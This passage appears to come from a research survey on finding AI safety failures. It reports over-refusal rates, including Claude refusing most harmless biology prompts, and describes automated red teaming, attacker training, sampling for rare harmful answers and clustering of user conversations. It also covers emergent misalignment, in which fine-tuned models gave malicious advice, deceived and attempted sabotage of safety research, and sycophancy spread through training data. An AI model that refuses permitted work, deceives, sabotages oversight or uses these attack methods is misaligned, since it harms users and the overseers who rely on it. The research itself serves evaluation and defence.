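Current models rarely make this mistake on XSTest, but they make it more often on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look unsafe. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports tests from August 2026 in which six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts and between 15.2% and 45.2% of the FalseReject prompts.

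The low refusal rates on XSTest are evidence against the simplest reading of Golchin and Wetter's results, that models refuse prompts because of certain words. A model that did this would refuse many XSTest prompts. The FalseReject results suggest that the improvement is incomplete. Developers have had years to train on prompts like those in XSTest, so models may have learnt the familiar cases without learning the general distinction between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. FalseReject may also contain more prompts on which reasonable people would disagree.

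Refusal rates can be far higher in a sensitive field. In *RefusalBench* (May 2026), which uses biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, each given to the model five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no requests, harmless or not. The difference may reflect how cautious each company chose to be about biology rather than a reaction to particular words.

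Collections of harmful prompts alone cannot reveal this error. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AdvBench.

### Searching from a skewed set of seeds

Golchin and Wetter, and Islam and colleagues, examined finished collections, not the methods that produced them, so neither audit shows that similarity search caused the repetition or the missing terms. A search starting from these collections should pass on their skew, but this is an inference from how the searches work, not a measured result.

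Repetition matters most when a search ranks items by their average similarity to all the seeds. Suppose a team has five seeds, with embeddings made up for this example. Four are near-identical requests to hack a government database, with the embedding (1, 0), and one is a request to forge a prescription, with the embedding (0, 1). The pool contains a new hacking request at (0.96, 0.28) and a new forgery request at (0.28, 0.96).

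| Scoring rule | Hacking request | Forgery request |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to all five seeds | 0.824 | 0.416 |
| Average after merging the four copies | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Similarity to the closest seed | 0.960 | 0.960 |

The two new requests are equally close to a known harm, but the first rule scores the hacking request almost twice as high because it counts the same seed four times. If the selection is limited in size, hacking requests could fill it. Merging duplicates or scoring by the closest seed solves this. But under the closest-seed rule the copies add almost nothing, so a search from all 520 AdvBench prompts would find little more than a search from the 207 distinct ones.

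Active learning could also carry over the wording of the initial training data. A first classifier trained on AdvBench might learn to associate phrases such as "without getting caught" with harm, and the highest-probability rule would then tend to select more requests with the same phrasing.

The team might not notice any of this if it tests the classifier on prompts from the same collection. When a prompt has one near-identical copy, splitting the collection randomly in half puts the two copies on opposite sides about half the time. The classifier can then score well by recognising requests that are nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

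Removing duplicates does not add missing harms. A keyword list taken from the twelve English collections would not contain "yaba". A similarity search might still find prompts that use the word, because an embedding could place it near "methamphetamine". This depends on how much Bengali the embedding network has learnt.

A team could test this by hiding the native speakers' Bengali prompts in a large pool of ordinary Bengali messages. It would then search the pool using AdvBench prompts as seeds and count how many of the hidden prompts it recovered from each category. Repeating the search with a few Bengali prompts added as seeds would show how many of the prompts missed the first time a native speaker could help recover with an afternoon's work.

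## Searching for failures without known examples: automated red teaming and clustering

A search that starts from AdvBench prompts will mostly find more requests like them. Two other methods depend less on known examples. In automated red teaming, one language model writes attacks on another, and researchers can reward the attacker for trying attacks that differ from its earlier ones. In clustering, a program groups real conversations by similarity, and people look for groups they did not expect.

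### Two ways to reward difference

In a common form of automated red teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring prompts. An attacker trained only on this score tends to find something that works and repeat it.

One remedy is a novelty reward. The attacker's reward becomes

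reward = h + w × n

where h is the harm score, n is how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, and w is a weight. Suppose w is 0.5 (the numbers here are invented). A near-copy of an old attack with h = 0.95 and n = 0.05 earns 0.975. A less harmful but newer attack with h = 0.70 and n = 0.60 earns 1.00, so training favours it. Novelty has a price, however. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, note that earlier methods for increasing variety lowered the success rate.

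The other remedy, quality-diversity search, uses a grid with a row for each type of harm and a column for each style of attack, such as role play or slang. Each cell keeps the prompts with the highest harm scores. A new prompt is compared only with others in its cell, so a weak attack can be kept if the cell is empty. Rainbow Teaming, an early version, repeatedly rewrites stored prompts to suit other combinations of harm and style.

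Unlike the determinantal point process in SPARD, which picks varied examples from a fixed pool, an attacker can write prompts that no pool contains.

### Measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures how many of a text's words or short phrases also occur in the other texts. Researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more variety. The score depends entirely on wording, so the same trick in different words counts as new.

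Mean embedding distance is less easily fooled by paraphrase. For n texts it is

D = 2 ÷ (n × (n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(a, b))

where the sum runs over every pair of embeddings a and b.

Word and embedding measures can rank methods differently. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of rewriting attack prompts, most from the viewpoint of an invented person, and generated 2,000 prompts with each. Rewriting as a stay-at-home mother ranked sixth for word variety but first on an embedding measure of how differently the successful prompts had changed from their starting versions.

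Other measures sort the failures into a list of K categories. The simplest is the share of categories with at least one failure. Two more use p, the share of all failures that fall in a category:

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when all failures are in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly across all categories. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of categories.

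Suppose a red team uses two attackers, each of which finds 100 failures, and sorts the failures into fraud, hate and weapons. The first attacker's failures split 90/5/5 and the second's split 34/33/33. In the last row, the team adds a fourth category, in which the second attacker has found no failures.

| Failures per category | Categories reached | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
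| 90, 5, 5 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 34, 33, 33, 0 | 75% | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Both attackers reach the same share of categories, although nine tenths of the first attacker's failures are fraud. Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index both reveal this imbalance, but they weight rare categories differently. In the first row, each of the two small categories contributes 38% of the entropy, while its squared share changes the Gini–Simpson index by only 0.0025. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both measures for the failures it found in AI agents.

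Suppose the fourth category is encouragement of eating disorders. Until somebody adds it to the list, the second attacker gets perfect scores on all three measures, because the measures use only the shares of listed categories. Adding it lowers two of the scores but leaves the Gini–Simpson index at 0.67, because an empty category contributes zero to the sum.

Finding such a failure by accident might not help either. If the judge has to choose a category from the list, it will put the failure in the closest one, and the new kind of harm will look like a slight increase in a known kind.

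### Filling a grid of harms and styles

Wang and colleagues built Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT) because they doubted that prompts with distant embeddings expose different risks. Two prompts can be far apart because one is set in a hospital and the other on a ship, yet use the same trick to get the same harmful answer.

Their grid combines the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, with 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. They trained four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. At each step, the system picks a category c and a style s and asks an attacker for a matching prompt. The reward is

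r = P(c) × P(s) × h

where P(c) and P(s) are the judges' probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style, and h is the harm score. An attacker asked for a privacy violation in slang earns almost nothing for a successful fraud attack in formal English.

The table shows the share of cells filled for three target models. The results for trained attackers are averages of five runs.

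| Source of the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Attacker rewarded for harm alone | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Attacker that seeks varied embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

One of the two public datasets was AdvBench, which is very repetitive. Another automated method first rewrote the public prompts, raising coverage to between 32% and 37%, and the attackers trained on the result. QDRT then filled nearly every cell, which is good evidence that rewarding difference can extend coverage well beyond that of the starting examples. The team still had to specify what to look for, but could use names and short descriptions instead of examples. A grid alone is not enough. Rainbow Teaming also used one but filled only 40% to 66% of the cells, though it started from the public prompts without the rewritten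 ones.

Seeking varied embeddings raised coverage by 12 to 17 percentage points over rewarding harm alone, but it still left a fifth to a quarter of the cells empty. Embedding distance is therefore a useful but imprecise guide to variety.

The comparison favours QDRT, because it is the only method in the table that trained on the grid used for scoring. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, and QDRT still had the best combined score for harm and variety. This rules out quirks in one model's labelling as the explanation, but the list of styles stayed the same. A harm outside Llama Guard's 14 categories would probably get a low harm score, and training would then steer the attackers away from it. Wang and colleagues leave tests with other lists to future work.

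The attacks in filled cells also need to be read, because a high score may not mean a harmful answer. The paper prints the attack that scored as most harmful for each style. The judge gave the one for "technical terms" 0.998 out of 1, but the attack is barely coherent, and the printed part of the answer outlines a workshop where children explore creativity and social media.

### Attackers that lose variety as they learn

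Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of an attacker model's attacks changes when training doesn't reward variety. The study aimed to reproduce a loss of variety reported for the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Tava trained such a pair in three separate runs, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the defender.

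In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench requests and earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training rule compares each reward r with the others for the same request:

advantage = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is close to 4, and the other 15 have about −0.25 each. The attacker therefore shifts strongly towards the attack that worked. A new kind of successful attack gets no more reward than a copy of an old one.

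To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other AdvBench requests after every update. The remaining spread is the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's mean distance. The table shows the results after 24 updates.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining spread | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Remaining spread, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
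| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Successes that use a hypothetical | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers' spread fell by almost two fifths as they became far more successful. A team that tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Checking the spread early could also have misled the team, because in one run it had risen by 66% after two updates.

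Part of the loss comes from the attacks growing longer, because longer attacks have more similar embeddings even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the loss is smaller, around 30%, with wide margins of error.

Tava also labelled each successful attack with the closest of seven strategy descriptions. Hypothetical framing, in which the attacker presents the request as a story or thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 in the last three updates. But normalised entropy over the strategies fell clearly only in Run 1, from at least 0.47 in the first 20 updates to between 0.29 and 0.38 in the last four. In Run 3, most successes were still divided among four strategies. The spread had shrunk just as much in that run, so attacks can become more alike while still using different strategies.

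An attack was labeled "Other" if its cosine similarity to all seven descriptions was below 0.25. None of the 6,177 successes in Tava's comparison of early and late attacks got this label. Either no new strategy appeared, or the threshold was too low to detect one.

Tava stopped training, partly because of the budget, just after all three runs had fallen below the study's threshold of 0.75. This timing makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are. No run used a novelty reward, so the study cannot show whether one would have prevented the loss.

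### Varied answers to the same prompt

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the prompts fixed and varied the answers. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply occasionally. If it does so with probability ρ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N tries is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N

For ρ = 1%, this is 15% with 16 answers, 47% with 64 and almost 100% with 1,024. But generating 1,024 full answers is expensive, and most will be refusals. The researchers' method saves computation by discarding answers early:

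1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers.
2. Keep 256 that are varied and that the model considers probable, which helps to exclude nonsense.
3. Extend these by 64 tokens and keep 64 of them by the same rule.
4. Complete the 64 that remain.

The selection rule adds the average probability of the answers to their mean embedding distance, multiplied by a weight. Hajra and colleagues left a harm judge out of this step because the search could then discard harmful answers that the judge missed. A person or model still has to judge at the end which answers are harmful.

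They tested four openly available models on 100 prompts from each of four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The table shows the average share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer. Diverse beam search is an older method for generating varied text.

| Method | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |
| Selection for variety | 83% | 96% |

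With 64 answers, selection for variety found nearly as much as 1,024 full random answers, in 8% to 29% of the time.

Hajra and colleagues then fine-tuned one model to prefer refusals to the harmful answers each method had found, and tested it by sampling 64 random answers per prompt. Before this training, 75% of prompts drew a harmful answer. The figure fell to 41% with failures from diverse beam search, 36% with those from random sampling and 24% with the more varied failures from their own method. They attribute the larger drop to this variety. But their method also usually found more harmful answers per prompt than random sampling did, so some of the benefit may come from the number of failures.

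This is the most direct evidence here that searching for variety produces better safety training data. But every prompt came from a public collection, so the evidence only covers rare answers to familiar requests. The method also assumes that harmful answers are not too rare and that their embeddings differ from those of refusals. With the larger Qwen3-32B, sampling 1,024 random answers found a harmful one for only 56% of AdvBench prompts, and selection for variety found one for 43% with 64 answers. Adding a short phrase that encouraged the model to agree raised the rate for selection from 43% to 100%, so varying both prompts and answers may find more failures than varying either alone.

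### Clustering real conversations

Clustering can bring up harms that no attacker was told to look for, because it starts from what users actually do. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done.
2. An embedding network turns each summary into an embedding.
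3. A method called k-means places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps.
4. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for people to browse.

Clustering can work with the same kind of embedding that fails in a seed search, because it requires harmful items to resemble each other rather than anything the team already knows. In the invented example, if the veiled threats that the seed search missed are close to one another, k-means can put them in a cluster of their own.

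In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In real conversations, Clio has found a type of harm that searching items one at a time cannot detect. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role play. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of the abusive groups used formats that would have evaded a search for fixed strings of text.

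Clusters can also reveal gaps in a safety classifier. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations its classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A team could use such clusters to decide which training examples to add, but this comparison would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

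Later projects have used clustering to look beyond preset lists. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clustered simulated crisis scenarios to find themes outside its own harm categories, and clustered chatbots' harmful replies to find distinct types of failure. *LOGOS* (2025), which uses language models to build categories from data, compared its clusters with an existing list of ways in which AI agents fail. Eight clusters, including one for mishandled passwords and permissions, matched nothing on the list. Two listed failures, including withholding information, had no matching cluster.

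Researchers still use Clio, sometimes with categories they define in advance. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applied it to 249,834 conversations and described them by 17 attributes, such as how critical the task was. It reports a normalised entropy of 0.75 for task criticality, which means the conversations were fairly well spread over the given values. This figure doesn't measure whether those values covered everything users did.

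### Single cases inside large clusters

A harmful conversation that resembles no other still ends up in a cluster, because k-means assigns every item to one. Suppose it lands among 499 harmless conversations, which all have a concern rating of 1, while its own rating is 5. The cluster's average is

(499 × 1 + 5) ÷ 500 = 1.008

A cluster of 500 conversations with a single harmful one looks no different from a harmless cluster. If the model that writes the description reads 50 of them, it has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one, and even then it may leave that conversation out of a summary of what the cluster has in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

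Analysts could instead read the conversations farthest from their cluster's centre. Most of these would probably be odd rather than harmful. Picking the most unusual images did badly in the searches for rare classes for the same reason.

Privacy rules remove more of the rare cases. In ordinary use, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives the example of a cluster with fewer than 50 chats. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this rule off and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

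In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system from Google that does not use embeddings, which they say lose much of the detail in the summaries. A language model writes a summary and some keywords for each conversation, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and assigns each conversation to a topic or to none. The system then looks for smaller topics within each group, including the conversations without a topic. This gives unusual conversations a second chance at being assigned a topic, but the topics still come from frequent keywords, so a unique case is unlikely to get its own.

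The private version also removes rare keywords, to meet a standard called differential privacy. For any possible output,

P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it) + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including a particular conversation can make any output at most about 11% more likely. The published topics therefore cannot reliably reveal that one person asked for something uniquely dangerous. A company that wants to find such a request needs a separate search with access to individual conversations.

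### Estimating what remains unseen

Failures that occur only once are still useful, because they help testers estimate how much they have not yet found. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a method from the 1950s, called Good–Turing estimation, to AI testing. In its basic form,

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ failures seen

If 100 failures include six types that occurred once each, the estimate is 6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next test session will show a new type of failure. The limit remains valid even if testers check it repeatedly and stop when they like the result. It also held in an experiment that counted a failure as new if the embedding of its description was not similar enough to that of any earlier failure.

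These estimates require a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same type, though not a complete list of categories. If the testers reclassify the six one-off failures as fraud, and fraud is already common in their results, the estimate falls from 6% to zero even though the model is no safer. The estimates also apply only to further tests of the same kind, so a low figure from 100 sessions in English does not show what would happen in Bengali.

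## Training data that looks harmless and still makes a model harmful

Most of the methods described so far search for items that are harmful in themselves or that lead a model to give harmful answers. Some training data contains no such items, and its harm appears only in how a model behaves after training on it, so even a perfect search for harmful items would miss it.

### Emergent misalignment

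In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

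*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that study. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code with a stated educational purpose did not have the effect either. The second control matters more for data selection because its code was also insecure. A filter that checked only the code would treat this dataset and the original alike, although only the original makes the model harmful.

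In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who screens data by reading it. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the graders counted as incoherent.

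The rate of misbehaviour varies widely. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on an equal mixture of secure and insecure code and measured an "evil" score of only about 1 out of 100. Many of the test questions, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, invite misbehaviour, so neither figure predicts how often a user would see it.

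Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Bad advice on cars therefore seems to strengthen a general villainous persona that the model already represents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to a million web documents from a pretraining collection and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A pretraining filter for dangerous knowledge would not target such stories.

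A model can learn to be harmful only on the narrow task it was trained on, but ordinary training usually makes it harmful more generally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) produced a narrowly harmful model by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. The generally harmful model fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to disturbance, which may be why it is the usual result.

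Realistic data has given milder results so far. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learnt to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it deceived more and sabotaged oversight more. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours about a worse case, in which a model trained by Anthropic learnt to cheat on coding tasks and then attempted sabotage when the company had it help with safety research in a real codebase.

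### Subliminal learning

An expert could find the mistakes in insecure code and wrong advice, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that data can pass on a trait with no visible sign of it. A teacher model, instructed to be obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model then trains only on the numbers. When someone asks for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example given in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

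The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained base model. A team that trains on text from an unrelated model therefore faces less risk than a company that trains a new version of its model on the old one's output. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the risk may be smaller when a company trains all of a model's parameters.

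In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a small model. In November, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data in small models (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

### Gradient similarity

If reading an example does not reveal the harm, a team can estimate what training on it would do. During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicts the answer in an example. The gradient g(x) of an example x lists how strongly its loss depends on each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient similarity of a candidate x and a known harmful example h is

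similarity = cos(g(x), g(h))

Text similarity measures whether two examples are about the same thing, while gradient similarity measures whether they would change the model in the same way. A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share a topic and many words, but training on them can push the model in opposite directions. A list of health tips resembles neither, but it may push the model in the same direction as the harmful answer, because in both the assistant does what the user asked.

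The reason this works is a short calculation. One training step on x with step size η changes the parameters by −η × g(x), and the loss on h then falls by approximately

η × (g(x) · g(h))

In an invented example, a model has two parameters, g(h) is (2, 0) and g(x) is (3, 4). The cosine between them is 6 ÷ (2 × 5), or 0.6. With η = 0.01, a step on x lowers the loss on h by about 0.06, so the harmful answer becomes more likely even though the model never trained on it. The approximation holds for one small step, but real training takes thousands of steps.

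### Finding ordinary examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradients to find the ordinary training examples that most weaken a model's refusals. They first removed openly harmful entries from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. For comparison, they used ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They scored each remaining example by its gradient's similarity to the average gradient of the harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average for the safe ones.

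After training on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked highest by gradients, Llama-2-7B-Chat fully complied with 66.5% of the AdvBench requests. It fully complied with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Ranking by the model's internal activity instead of gradients led to slightly higher compliance on Alpaca (71.0%) but lower compliance on Dolly (31.8%, against 53.3% for gradients).

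Subtracting the similarity to safe answers was essential. Without this step, the 100 Alpaca examples ranked lowest, and so supposedly safest, raised compliance to 53.1%, more than the 46.6% from those ranked highest. When the similarity was subtracted, the bottom 100 produced 3.8% compliance.

All ten references came from one category of harm, while the test requests came from several. This suggests that a team doesn't need an example of every harm to find data that weakens refusals in general, although AdvBench is a repetitive test. The score also misses some harmful data. Hsiung and colleagues did even more damage with a cluster of ordinary list requests.

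### Screening by internal activity

Gradients are expensive to compute, so some methods use activations, the numbers that represent a model's internal activity as it reads a text. DataShield, the method of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, resembles DataRx, but it looks for ordinary examples to remove instead of safety examples to add. The team averages the activations for 100 harmful answers and subtracts the average for refusals of the same requests. The result, v, is the direction of compliance. With h for the average activations over an answer, the score of a training example is

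score = (h(dataset answer) − h(model's answer)) · v

The team removes the examples with the highest scores. To save time, it uses the model's activations at the end of the request to approximate the model's answer.

The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4 requests after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, with the worst-scoring 20% removed. LARF is another activation-based method.

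| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.0% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| Nothing removed | 61.8% | 23.8% | 61.8% |
| Gradients (He and colleagues) | 52.0% | 17.8% | 60.3% |
| Activations (LARF) | 39.5% | 15.0% | 34.8% |
| Activations (DataShield) | 32.5% | 14.3% | 26.8% |

DataShield removed more than half of the added harm, but two of the three models still gave harmful answers almost three times as often as before fine-tuning. The results for Dolly are less trustworthy because two rows of Llama 3 figures reappear under Qwen2.5, probably through a copying error.

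Zhang and colleagues also ranked the data with Llama Guard 3, which classifies the text itself. It was better at finding dangerous examples than safe ones. After Llama 3 was trained on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe, 82.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 91.0% for DataShield's selection and 37.0% for a random selection. But training on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated safest still made 66.8% of answers harmful, compared with 2.0% for DataShield's safest.

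### Gradient screening on a million examples

Reddy and colleagues saved computation and storage by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model and compressing them. This let them score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They compared each example with 43,469 known unsafe answers, removed the most similar 20%, and called the rest SafeTulu.

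They then attacked the trained models with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% removed by a model reading the text | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
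| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

SafeTulu did best on all three models, and general ability scores mostly stayed close to those from the full dataset. It also did best against a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, but by a smaller margin. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% cancelled the benefit for Llama, and the attack then succeeded 39.0% of the time.

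The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that are largely safety data. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal. The filter scores examples only by their similarity to unsafe answers, so the score may still partly reflect their subject. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers, as He and colleagues did, should reduce this effect, but their full method performed worse here.

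Emergent misalignment was a harder test. Reddy and colleagues scored secure and insecure code examples using harmful answers from the misaligned models as references. They then measured how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.865 for a misaligned Mistral model and 0.604 for a misaligned Qwen model, but 0.431 and 0.552 for the same models before insecure-code training. The method was therefore close to chance before that training, the only time when filtering could have prevented the misalignment. After a failure, it could help a team work out which data to remove before training again.

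### Some bad examples do more damage than others

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some bad examples cause more misalignment than others. They used influence functions, which adjust gradient similarity for the curvature of the loss around the model's current parameters. Removing a random 20% of the bad career advice barely changed the 45% misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a text classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

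However, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly when the two were mixed, scoring 0.9998 on the measure Reddy and colleagues used, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Classifying the text therefore works better for finding bad advice, although influence scores are better for ranking it by the damage it does.

Neither ranking makes it safe to leave some bad advice in the dataset. Training on about 300 randomly chosen examples, 5% of the dataset, produced as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. The training data in that experiment contained only bad advice, so the same 300 examples might do less harm among thousands of good ones.

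### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A simple filter removes the training examples that lie furthest along this direction. A slower version scores each example by how much further along it lies than the model's own answer, which gives a score of the same form as DataShield's.

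Kowal and colleagues timed these methods on 1,000 examples. The simple filter took 57 seconds, the version that uses the model's own answers took 142 seconds, and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting a compute-heavy preparatory step. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the simple filter and 13 days with influence functions.

The fast methods worked well when the training data was close to the trait, as with bad medical advice or extreme opinions. On maths problems with wrong solutions, the simple filter sometimes failed completely to find the damaging examples, while gradient-based methods did better. Teams most need help with this kind of data, because wrong maths doesn't resemble the harmful behaviour it can cause.

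A model trained on the 5% of a real collection of conversations that the simple filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on the whole collection. Its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3, though both scores are low. About 2% to 3% of the collection was openly toxic, so part of the improvement may have come from removing text that an ordinary filter would catch.

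These methods need fewer known harms than a seed search does, but the team still has to specify which trait to look for. For example, a vector for evil might not reveal data that makes a model flatter its users.

### Harm spread over a whole dataset

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that removing examples did not work at all in one real training pipeline. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then told it that it was wrong. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before a stage called preference training and 32% of the time after it.

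Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give in to the user in any of them. The preferred answers also agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones.

The cause was which models had written the answers. In almost half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on that part of the data alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The texts were identical in both runs, so filtering each text separately could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

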